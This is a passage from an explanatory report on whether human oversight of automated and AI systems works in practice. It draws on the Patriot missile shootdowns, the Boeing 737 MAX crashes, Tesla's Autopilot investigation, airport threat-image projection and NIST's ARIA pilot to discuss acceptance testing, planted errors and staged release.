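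Staff could also detect this kind of fault by checking the score against the records. They would have found no such contradiction if the records had been wrong or the model had given too much weight to a family's poverty. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the study provides less evidence about large errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues also compared the displayed score with the recalculated one, not with what later happened to the child. Their result shows that staff responded to the tool's faults, but not how many children this protected.

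Buyers can have an assessor check before deployment whether users have independent evidence. The hospital's doctors do, because they see the scan as well as the tool's answer, but a bank employee who sees only an applicant's credit score and the AI's recommendation does not. The assessor can then plant errors that the evidence would expose and see whether people use the evidence. Later observation is needed to find out whether they still use it after a year of mostly correct scores.

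### Errors that nobody noticed

De-Arteaga and colleagues could study the incorrect scores because someone had found the fault, the county had disclosed it, and the correct scores could still be calculated. These conditions are rarely all met. Observers normally see only the errors that people caught, and perhaps those that caused enough damage for someone to complain. If a hospital's doctors report fewer errors by an AI tool each month, the tool may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped checking for errors.

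A random audit of accepted results can help find errors that users missed. If a second doctor re-reads 300 randomly chosen scans that the first doctors passed as clear and finds no bleed, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the passed scans contain one that the second doctor would recognise. An audit of this size is less likely to catch rarer errors. If one passed scan in 1,000 contains a bleed, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including any.

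The second doctor may overlook the same subtle bleeds as the first. A better check is to see which patients return with symptoms, as screening services do when they count interval cancers. This takes longer and misses patients who recover without treatment or go to another hospital.

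## Accident investigations

When a missed error causes a serious accident, investigators reconstruct what people saw and did in the minutes before it, and can compare this with what the designers and buyers had assumed about them. Three well-documented cases are the US Army's Patriot missile system, the Boeing 737 MAX and Tesla's Autopilot. The 737 MAX accidents involved conventional automation, not AI, but Boeing also had to predict whether pilots would notice the automation's error and correct it in time.

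### Patriot crews in 2003

Patriot shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017) worked on the system for decades as an engineering psychologist. In *Patriot Wars*, he traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

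The Army at first told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot had to engage ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to handle each step. The Army regarded the results as a success and came to rely on automatic mode, despite reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people.

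Razin and Alexander compare the Army's earlier tests with what crews faced in the war. The tests included a few attempts to intercept aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. During the war, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that no test track had contained.

Suppose the Army had used 500 test tracks and Patriot had identified all of them correctly. By the 3/*n* rule, this would support an upper bound of 0.6% on the error rate, which allows up to 120 misidentified aircraft in 20,000 sorties. To support a bound of one in 10,000, the Army would have needed about 30,000 tracks. Even that many would have been little help if none had the features that led Patriot to misidentify aircraft.

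Patriot's success against missiles made the problem easy to overlook. In 2003 it intercepted all nine of the enemy ballistic missiles it engaged, but Hawley counts 11 engagements, and the other two were against friendly aircraft.

### A veto that nobody used

According to Razin and Alexander, the operators had the time and means to prevent both losses. They could have examined the track, concluded that it was not a missile, and either stopped the launch or destroyed the interceptor in flight. They did not because their training had taught them to trust the system, even when it displayed something unusual.

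Hawley reports that the Army's board of inquiry criticised the training of Patriot crews for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Crews qualified by carrying out set procedures correctly, so a crew that would never have overridden the system could still pass. Such training can make the operator's veto useless in automatic mode, when Patriot fires unless the operator stops it. Operators have to doubt the display before they use the veto, and these crews had little practice at that.

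The second shootdown also involved confusion about modes. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted to review each launch beforehand, so they kept the launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode. When radar interference produced a false missile track, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare for a launch, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once. The interceptor found no missile, and its seeker picked up the F-18 instead.

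A formal search like the one for the supervised car could have found this sequence, but only if the analyst had known about the standby procedure. Commanders introduced it during the war, so an acceptance test years earlier could not have included it.

The board found that there was enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley calls this finding hindsight bias and considers the reprimand unwarranted. He doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an F-18. This conflicts with Razin and Alexander's view that the operators could have recognised the mistake.

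Recordings alone cannot settle the dispute, because what is obvious to an investigator may not be obvious to a crew with seconds to decide. The Army could show the same tracks, mixed with those of real missiles, to crews who do not know the case. If most of these crews also failed to intervene, that would be evidence against the training and the design and in favour of the tactical director.

Better tests might not have changed the Army's decision to rely on automatic mode. Hawley had warned about it in an unpublished paper in 1992, and he writes that operational tests after the Gulf War produced some of the same kinds of incidents. The Army did not act on the warning or the test results. A law had required "positive human control" of such systems for years, but nobody had clearly defined the term. In Hawley's experience, developers and users considered the requirement met if there was little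 more than a person at the control station.

After 2003, the Army added checks before launch and taught trainees to question the system's identifications, but it did not substantially lengthen the training. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. This supports the Pentagon's recommendation to include free play, or unscripted events, in tests, but such tests offer no protection if the buyer accepts the system regardless of the results.

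### The assumed pilot of the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS responded to a sensor that measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and again in March 2019, a sensor gave a false reading, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

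Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would activate by mistake. As NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains, Boeing assumed that pilots would

- readily recognise the unwanted movement,
- counter it immediately with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength, and
- follow a memorised procedure to deal with the failure.

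That procedure includes setting two cutout switches that stop all electrical movement of the stabiliser. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, allowed them. Because Boeing expected a prompt response, it classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". This classification determined which safety requirements the design had to meet.

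Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator, but it created the fault by moving the stabiliser directly. The control column became heavier, the trim wheel turned and the nose went down. In the accident flights, the false sensor reading also activated the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the captain's and first officer's speed and altitude readings differed. The simulator test left out these warnings, so it could not show whether pilots would recognise the stabiliser problem among them.

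### Three crews and the same fault

On the Lion Air flight, the first to crash, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots repeatedly countered it but did not fully counter the last few movements. MCAS stopped when they used their trim switches and started again five seconds later. These interruptions may have made the fault harder to recognise, because Boeing had assumed that pilots would identify a continuous movement as a runaway stabiliser.

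After that crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual revision that described the signs of a false sensor reading and told pilots to set the switches to cutout and leave them there. Four months later, an Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still out of trim and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest that the switches were back in their normal position about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. So knowing about the switches was not enough to recover the aircraft.

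On the first aircraft's previous flight, a different Lion Air crew had faced the same fault. They countered several movements before the captain used the cutout switches. He switched the system back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off for the rest of the flight. The crew landed safely but did not respond as quickly as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that the pilots' responses differed across the three flights and did not match Boeing's assumptions on any of them.

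The NTSB published its report while both accident investigations were still under way and made seven recommendations to the FAA. It said that manufacturers that assume pilots will respond immediately and correctly to a failure should consider the effect of every alert that could accompany it. If pilots might respond differently, manufacturers should improve the design, procedures or training. The NTSB recommended both steps for other airliners as well as the 737 MAX, and said the FAA should inform foreign regulators.

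The NTSB also recommended that the FAA develop robust methods for validating assumptions about pilots and then make those methods part of certification. In its last two recommendations, the NTSB called for standards for cockpit tools that direct pilots to the most urgent action when many alerts appear, and for such tools to be required. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that existing methods for assessing human error were not "very satisfactory".

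A small but realistic test can refute an assumption as strong as Boeing's. If one crew in three failed to respond promptly to the full set of alerts, a simulator test of ten crews would have a 98% chance of including at least one that failed. The test mainly needs to simulate the cause of the fault, here a false sensor reading, so that the pilots also face the other effects of that reading.

### Autopilot and attentive drivers

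Tesla's Autopilot controls speed and steering, and the driver has to supervise it constantly. Its safety therefore depends on drivers paying attention and on the car detecting when they do not. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in August 2021 because of a series of crashes in which cars on Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles, according to its *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary* (2022).

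NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and closed the investigation in April 2024. It set aside 489 of them, for example because data were missing or another driver was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the Tesla hit something in its path. Another 145 cars left the road after losing grip, and 111 left it after the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering accidentally. Those 111 cars still controlled their speed, so the drivers might not have noticed that the steering was off.

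For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

NHTSA was also able to determine how drivers responded in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's criteria for engagement. Fortune (2022) reported that, at an earlier stage of the investigation, many were found to have had their hands on the steering wheel. Checking for hands on the wheel was therefore a poor proxy for attention to the road, and drivers can learn within weeks how to time their responses to the check.

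NHTSA also compared Autopilot with similar systems from other manufacturers and called Tesla an "industry outlier". Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and switched off its own steering if the driver persisted, which could discourage drivers from taking part. Competing systems paused and then resumed automatically. The name "Autopilot" could also lead people to overestimate the system. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concludes that weak checks on drivers, combined with permissive automation, led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. At least 13 fatal crashes involved such misuse.

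### The recall and its remedy

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, covering every model with any version of Autopilot. It acknowledged that the system's controls might not be sufficient to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that

- enlarged the attention warnings on some models and moved them higher on the screen,
- checked drivers more strictly just after they switched Autopilot on, and near traffic lights and other controls off the highway,
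- suspended Autopilot for a week after repeated inattention, and
- offered a setting with which steering by the driver switches off speed control as well as automatic steering.

NHTSA opened an investigation into the remedy on the day it closed its first investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites new crashes and early test results as reasons. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter sent to Tesla in May, reports 20 crashes of cars with the remedy installed, including all three types of crash the agency had identified before. With the cabin camera covered, testers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The new steering setting was off by default in recalled cars, and drivers could turn it on or off while driving.

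These preliminary findings show that the remedy did not eliminate the crashes, but they don't show how many it prevented. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the three types between August 2022 and August 2023, or about 17 a month. The 20 crashes after the recall came in about four and a half months, or fewer than five a month. The apparent drop is large, but the later count was preliminary and covered only cars that had received the update. A fair comparison needs the distance driven on Autopilot with and without the remedy, and NHTSA asked Tesla for those figures.

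The agency also asked how Tesla had validated the changes, including in evaluations with human participants, and whether it had predicted how many crashes they would prevent. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* quotes the safety researcher Philip Koopman, who doubted that Tesla had done much analysis to prove the changes would improve safety. His doubt doesn't show that they failed, but relying on drivers to notice a larger warning is a new assumption that needs its own test.

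NHTSA has continued a separate investigation of Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving system. It moved that investigation to a later stage in March 2026, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

### Why crash records do not give a failure rate

One accident can disprove the assumption that people will always respond correctly. It can also show the sequence of events that led to the failure, including the several alerts that came with a single false reading. But to estimate how often people fail, investigators would also need to know how often they succeed, and successful interventions usually go unreported.

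If drivers overlook one in ten of the hazards that Autopilot fails to handle, the 211 frontal crashes would come from 2,110 such hazards, and drivers would have dealt with the other 1,899. If drivers overlook only one in 1,000, the same number of crashes would come from 211,000 hazards. The crash files could look the same in both cases, even though drivers overlook hazards 100 times less often in the second. Similarly, the 82% figure for late or absent braking does not apply to drivers in general, because many who brake in time never enter the sample.

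Even crashes can be missing from the data. Tesla receives data automatically mainly when a crash sets off airbags or similar devices, but only 18% of crashes reported to the police set off airbags. NHTSA therefore examined how individual crashes happened and whether an attentive driver could have avoided them, rather than relying on a simple comparison of manufacturers' crash rates. In the first 737 MAX crash, the flight recorder also contained data from the aircraft's previous flight, so investigators know how that crew saved the aircraft. If the fault had disappeared after the safe landing, few people might have learned of that recovery.

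Comparing several accidents can show whether they have causes in common. *Meaning-less Human Control* considers the Patriot shootdowns together with the shootdowns of three airliners between 1988 and 2020. If a cause recurs, that is a good reason to test for it, but a set of accidents doesn't show how many crews stopped a wrong engagement.

Hindsight makes the missing test look more obvious than it was. It is now clear that Boeing should have simulated a false sensor reading on the 737 MAX with all the alerts it would trigger, but before the accidents this was one of many possible failures. Hindsight is less of a problem when someone warned of the particular failure beforehand, as Hawley did in 1992, though a fair judgement would also count warnings about failures that never happened. Hawley says that human factors specialists are good at predicting which kinds of errors will occur, but very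 poor at predicting their number and timing. An assessor can use such predictions to choose scenarios, but needs trials to estimate how often operators fail in them.

### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that people may blame the nearest human for an accident over which that person had little real control. She calls this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person in this position takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The recommended reprimand of the Patriot tactical director comes close to what she describes, if Hawley is right about how little the crews could have known.

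Records of who was in control can encourage such blame. In the 16 crashes that NHTSA examined at the earlier stage, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact on average, Fortune reported. An investigator with a log showing only who was steering at impact could therefore blame the driver, who had almost no time to act after the handover. But NHTSA stated that a driver's misuse does not necessarily rule out a defect in the vehicle, particularly if the design makes the misuse foreseeable, according to IoT World Today's *NHTSA Escalates Investigation into Tesla’s Autopilot* (2022).

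Elish's warning does not excuse every operator. A driver who looks at a phone while a truck is visible for ten seconds had a real chance to avoid the crash, and may share responsibility with the company that made this behaviour easy. However, NHTSA uses its "attentive driver" standard to decide whether a crash was avoidable. The standard does not measure how many ordinary drivers would still have been attentive after an hour of uneventful automation.

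An acceptance test can help investigators compare an operator involved in an accident with typical operators if assessors record what typical operators noticed, how long they took and which actions still worked. If most drivers in the trial needed five seconds to react and a driver later fails to react within three, investigators have evidence that the driver lacked the control the company assigned to them.

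## Acceptance with conditions: limited release, monitoring and retesting

A buyer who writes down assumptions about operators at acceptance can check them during use. Otherwise, an accident may be the first sign that one of them was wrong. Under conditional acceptance, the buyer accepts the system only for the users, tasks and workload of the trial, keeps testing it in service, and decides in advance which observations would end the acceptance. This is the main response to the limits of a single test, but it works only if the buyer finds problems before they do much harm and then acts on them.

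### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers in safety and cybersecurity write them routinely. Tate, who works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US non-profit research organisation, wants buyers of AI to do the same instead of asking for "trust" in general. He defines a trustworthy system as one that dependably does its job well, does nothing undesirable, and is used correctly by the people it is meant for. The supervised car may fail the last condition, because Tate holds that a car cannot be trustworthy if it sometimes needs a person to act suddenly and decisively after hours of boredom.

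He calls a system *assured* when the authorities who regulate its use are justifiably confident enough to allow it in a given setting. The argument therefore depends on whose confidence is needed, how much confidence the risks require, and how much the evidence supports. When American Airlines brought back the 737 MAX, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. This may have reassured passengers, but it was irrelevant to regulators.

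Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) explain in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that testing alone cannot provide this confidence, because an autonomous system, like an AI agent, has too many possible states to test or sample reliably. They point out that the US military already fields systems containing explosives and similar materials after analyses put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million, a probability no test could confirm directly. This precedent gives weaker support for using such analyses on human control, because engineers understand how a fuse fails much better than how a doctor's attention fails.

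### A case for the scan-reading tool

Suppose that a hospital group has 25 doctors who read head scans with the AI tool. It makes this claim: reading at most 100 scans a day, with at least two minutes for each, the doctors miss fewer than 5% of the urgent bleeds that version 3 of the tool marks as clear. A short assurance case could look like this:

| What has to be true | Evidence at acceptance | Assumption about people | Observation that withdraws acceptance |
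|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors can override the tool | An assessor overrides results on every screen | Doctors feel free to disagree with it | Managers discourage overrides because they slow the work |
| Doctors recognise its errors | The 25 doctors catch all of 150 planted errors | They will do as well on the errors they meet later | Doctors miss several errors of a kind absent from the trial |
| Doctors keep looking when errors are rare | Needless overrides hardly fall in a session without planted errors | Attention lasts for months | Doctors miss eight or more of 60 planted errors in a month |
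| Doctors have enough time | A staffing plan | Managers keep to the plan | Doctors exceed 100 scans a day, or spend under two minutes on each, for a week |
| Someone answers for the tool | A named doctor passes a test on its limits and accepts the role | The post stays filled | The post is vacant for a month |

The limit of eight misses keeps false alarms rare but can be slow to detect a moderate rise in the miss rate. If the doctors' true miss rate is exactly 5%, they will miss eight or more of 60 errors in only about 1% of months. If it has risen to 20%, they will reach the limit in 93% of months, so the hospital will probably notice in the first month. But if it has risen to 10%, twice what the claim allows, the chance of reaching the limit is only 25% in any one month and 82% over six months. These figures assume independent misses. If a few inattentive doctors account for most of the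 misses, false alarms will be more common.

A documented assumption can still be false, as Boeing's assumptions about pilots were. The last column is therefore the most important part of the case, because there the hospital commits to looking for evidence against its own claim. Tate gives no data on whether systems accepted with an assurance case fail less often than others.

### Planted threats at airports

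The hospital can model its monthly check on *threat image projection*, a method used in airports. During normal work, the system inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of passengers' bags. When a screener suspects a threat and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the inserted image. If not, staff examine the bag further. Screeners get practice with threats they would otherwise rarely see, and the airport learns how many they detect.

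Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. That is enough for comparing groups. For decisions with consequences for individual screeners, they recommend at least 0.8, which required 159 images per screener. In the last half-year, reaching 0.8 required 324, because nearly all screeners scored high and their scores differed less. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have come to recognise the images, of which the airport replaced at least 10% a year.

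The airport also sent people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items. In 1,184 of these covert tests, screeners found 79% of the items. Screeners who did better on planted images were more likely to find the real items, with 46% higher odds for each standard deviation increase in score. But on average they detected planted images more often than real items, so a screener who finds 90% of planted images should not be expected to find 90% of real items. The link between the two may not hold elsewhere, since an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another.

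This study comes closest to the missing comparison between catching an AI's errors in a test and catching them at work. However, its X-ray machines had no automated explosive detection, so the screeners searched the images themselves rather than checking a machine's answers. The study also had no comparison group without planted images, so it cannot show whether planting them helps people find real threats.

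Planted threats can also look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 such images, and the screeners judged 34% unrealistic. Some objects seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and some guns lay where no terrorist would hide them. The problem affected 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected into bags. Screeners who learn to look for these flaws could score well without getting better at finding weapons. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) had recommended a large library of threats that represent what screeners need to find.

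### Planting errors in AI review

Hospitals could avoid some of these flaws by inserting a complete old scan with a known bleed under a fictional patient's name, together with the wrong result the tool gave for it. The error is genuine, and no patient is harmed if the doctor overlooks it. Changing the tool's result for a real patient would be much more dangerous, because a doctor who accepts the altered result may send the patient home before anyone reveals the error.

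*Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?* (Phelps, Callen and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of radiologists in which 44% of the 153 respondents opposed using fictional patients to monitor performance and 31% were in favour. Most expected fictional patients to take time away from clinical work (89%) and to cause confusion when a radiologist phones in an abnormal result (84%). Only 10% of those invited replied, and the survey concerned radiologists' own performance, not their review of AI.

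A company can also plant errors in an AI agent's work, such as a command that would delete a customer's database. It can block the command even if the developer approves it. But an error written by a tester may be easier to spot than the agent's own, which can be part of a sensible-looking plan. Using real errors from the agent's logs only partly solves this, because they are limited to errors someone has already found. The old scans are biased in the same way, towards bleeds that a doctor eventually noticed.

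The supervised car allows the least testing during use. A delivery company cannot block the camera on a public road, but in light traffic it can trigger an unnecessary request for the driver to take over. This tests whether drivers respond to an alarm, but not whether they notice a failure when no alarm sounds.

The buyer also has to decide how many errors to plant. The 25 doctors read about 50,000 scans a month, so planting 60 errors a month raises the share of wrong results only from 0.1% to about 0.2%. That is enough to monitor the group, but each doctor would need more than three years to see 100 planted errors. Planting an error in one of every 100 scans would cut this to five months, but it would make wrong results 11 times as common as they are without planting.

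Planting errors permanently would change how doctors work, according to the formula for the best criterion. An operator with B's sensitivity who considers a missed bleed ten times as bad as a needless examination would catch about 51% of errors instead of 13%. In 10,000 real scans, there would be about four more bleeds found and 174 more needless examinations. That is worthwhile only if the hospital considers a missed bleed at least 46 times as bad as a needless examination. Permanent planting would remove one difference between test and use, because doctors would always work with planted errors, but the measured rate would apply only while the planting continued.

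### Staged release and the ARIA pilot

In a *staged release*, the buyer extends use in steps, each with its own condition. The hospital group could first run the tool on 10,000 scans without showing anyone the results. At one error per 1,000 scans, the group would find about ten errors and learn how well the tool works with its scanners, but it would learn nothing about its doctors. Next, one site could use the tool while a second doctor re-reads every scan. If the first doctors catch enough of the errors, the group can extend use to the other sites and replace the second reading with planted errors and random audits. Tate notes that each decision needs its own assurance case, since the evidence for starting a trial differs from the evidence for general use.

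A *field test* can come before the first stage. In this test, people use the system much as they would in ordinary life, under what NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls "pseudo-real world conditions". NIST tried this in the pilot of its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Five organisations submitted seven applications, which discussed a TV series without revealing the plot, planned meals around dietary restrictions, or planned trips (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*).

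The pilot had three levels of testing. Model testing used fixed prompts, red teaming used people who tried to make the application break its rules, and field testing used people who pursued their own questions. NIST combined assessors' judgements of the conversations with testers' questionnaires into risk scores from 0 to 10. NIST (2025) gives three examples:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
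|---|---|---|---|
| A, trips | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, TV series | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing one application with another, but comparing a single application's scores across tests is informative. A and B looked less risky in model testing than in field testing, while C looked more risky. The fixed meal prompts may explain C's score, since one asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better", which few people planning a barbecue would request.

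The pilot did not test calibrated trust. Field testers rated statements such as "I trust the application" on a four-point scale, but a rating given once, after the task, cannot show whether trust fell when an answer was wrong. Wrong answers were also difficult to count, because in 111 of 741 initial judgements assessors could not determine whether an application had broken its rules. A buyer who plans to monitor errors in service therefore has to define them first. The pilot also did not follow the applications into real use, so it cannot show whether field testing predicts what happens there better than model testing does.

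### When to test again

An acceptance limited to certain conditions should lapse when those conditions change. For the scan-reading tool, four changes matter most:

| Change | What may no longer hold | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Doctors know what its errors look like | Compare both versions on stored scans, then plant any new kind of error |
| New users | The staff resemble the doctors in the trial | Test each newcomer, and repeat the group trial when a third of the staff are new |
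| Higher workload | Doctors have time to look | Run a trial at the new workload before introducing it |
| Different error rate | Doctors override as readily as before | Measure misses and needless overrides again |

A new version can be more accurate and still make oversight worse. If it no longer misses large bleeds but starts to miss small ones, doctors may catch fewer of its errors. Unlike a staff change, an update can also introduce the same fault at every site. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once. The hospital group should therefore install an update at one site first, even if the supplier offers to update all of them overnight.

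A short test of newcomers can identify only serious problems. A doctor who catches all six planted errors could still have a miss rate of up to 39%, at 95% confidence. The group trial therefore has to be repeated as the staff changes.

Little research exists to help set a limit on workload. Alexander, Waite and colleagues (2022), in *Mandating Limits on Workload, Duty, and Speed in Radiology*, write that nobody has quantified how workload or duty hours affect radiologists' accuracy. The EU lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, but according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, little is known about how their performance develops over time. The safest limit is therefore the workload used in the trial, so a hospital that wants its doctors to read 130 scans a day should first test them at that workload.

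A falling error rate should trigger a retest too. Suppose the tool's errors fall from ten to five per 10,000 scans, and doctors who used to catch 60% of them now catch only 20%. Four bleeds per 10,000 scans still get past both the tool and the doctors, as many as before the change.

These checks need people other than the doctor reading the scan. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single results from *systemic* oversight, which monitors the system's behaviour over many cases, and *compliance* oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. A clinical safety officer could watch the monthly figures, and a compliance officer could suspend the tool if managers ignored them.

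### Objections to testing in use

The most serious objection is that patients may be harmed before the hospital has enough data. Staging limits this harm but does not prevent it. If doctors miss half of the tool's errors, a stage of 10,000 scans leaves about five missed bleeds, compared with 50 if the hospital group had started with 100,000. A second reading reduces the number further, and planted errors can let the hospital detect a decline without waiting for patients to return. None of this helps if a single failure is catastrophic. An air-defence system could shoot down an airliner in its first stage, so a buyer who cannot justify using it beforehand should not rely on monitoring to justify it later.

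Monitoring can also become surveillance of workers. Under EU rules, screeners whose detection of planted images falls below a minimum must take more training and pass a test before they resume work, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. In Phelps's survey, 72% of respondents expected fear of liability in court to be a barrier, and 67% expected the same of fear of disciplinary action. The hospital can address much of this concern by reporting only group results to managers, since its claim is about the group. Individual scores may also be too unreliable to justify personal consequences, as they were for 82% of screeners in the last half-year of Buser's study, who had seen too few planted images. But group results can hide one doctor who misses most errors. Showing doctors their own results and offering training is a reasonable compromise, though the hospital will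 still have to choose between privacy and safety if a doctor refuses the training.

Accepted systems are hard to withdraw. A hospital that has cut staff because an AI tool saves time may be unable to read its scans without it. Once a system is in wide use, even bad results may not lead to its withdrawal, as the Army's continued reliance on Patriot's automatic mode suggests. The buyer can write the conditions for withdrawal into the contract, keep enough doctors in practice to work without the tool, and let someone who is not responsible for the budget decide whether to withdraw it. The buyer should also commit to publishing the results. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems in a separate ARIA exercise, and that the findings never became public.

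Frequent updates are the hardest problem. If the supplier changes the model every month, the six months needed to detect a miss rate of 10% will cover six versions, and the result will not describe any of them. The hospital can check each update automatically on stored scans and repeat the human trial only when the errors change in kind or number. This saves time, but it assumes that doctors will respond to the new version as they did to the old one if the errors look similar. If the hospital can't assume this, it has to keep one version for at least six months, which delays improvements.

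No study described here compares conditional acceptance with a single test to see which prevents more harm. Gaube and colleagues list how to evaluate and monitor oversight among the open questions. A hospital group could provide part of the answer by planting errors for some of its doctors, chosen at random, and counting how many real patients return with a bleed that both doctor and tool had missed. If planting raised the share of errors caught from 13% to 51%, as the formula suggests for one error in every 100 scans, about 75,000 scans in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. More scans would be needed if misses cluster by doctor or if some patients go to another hospital.
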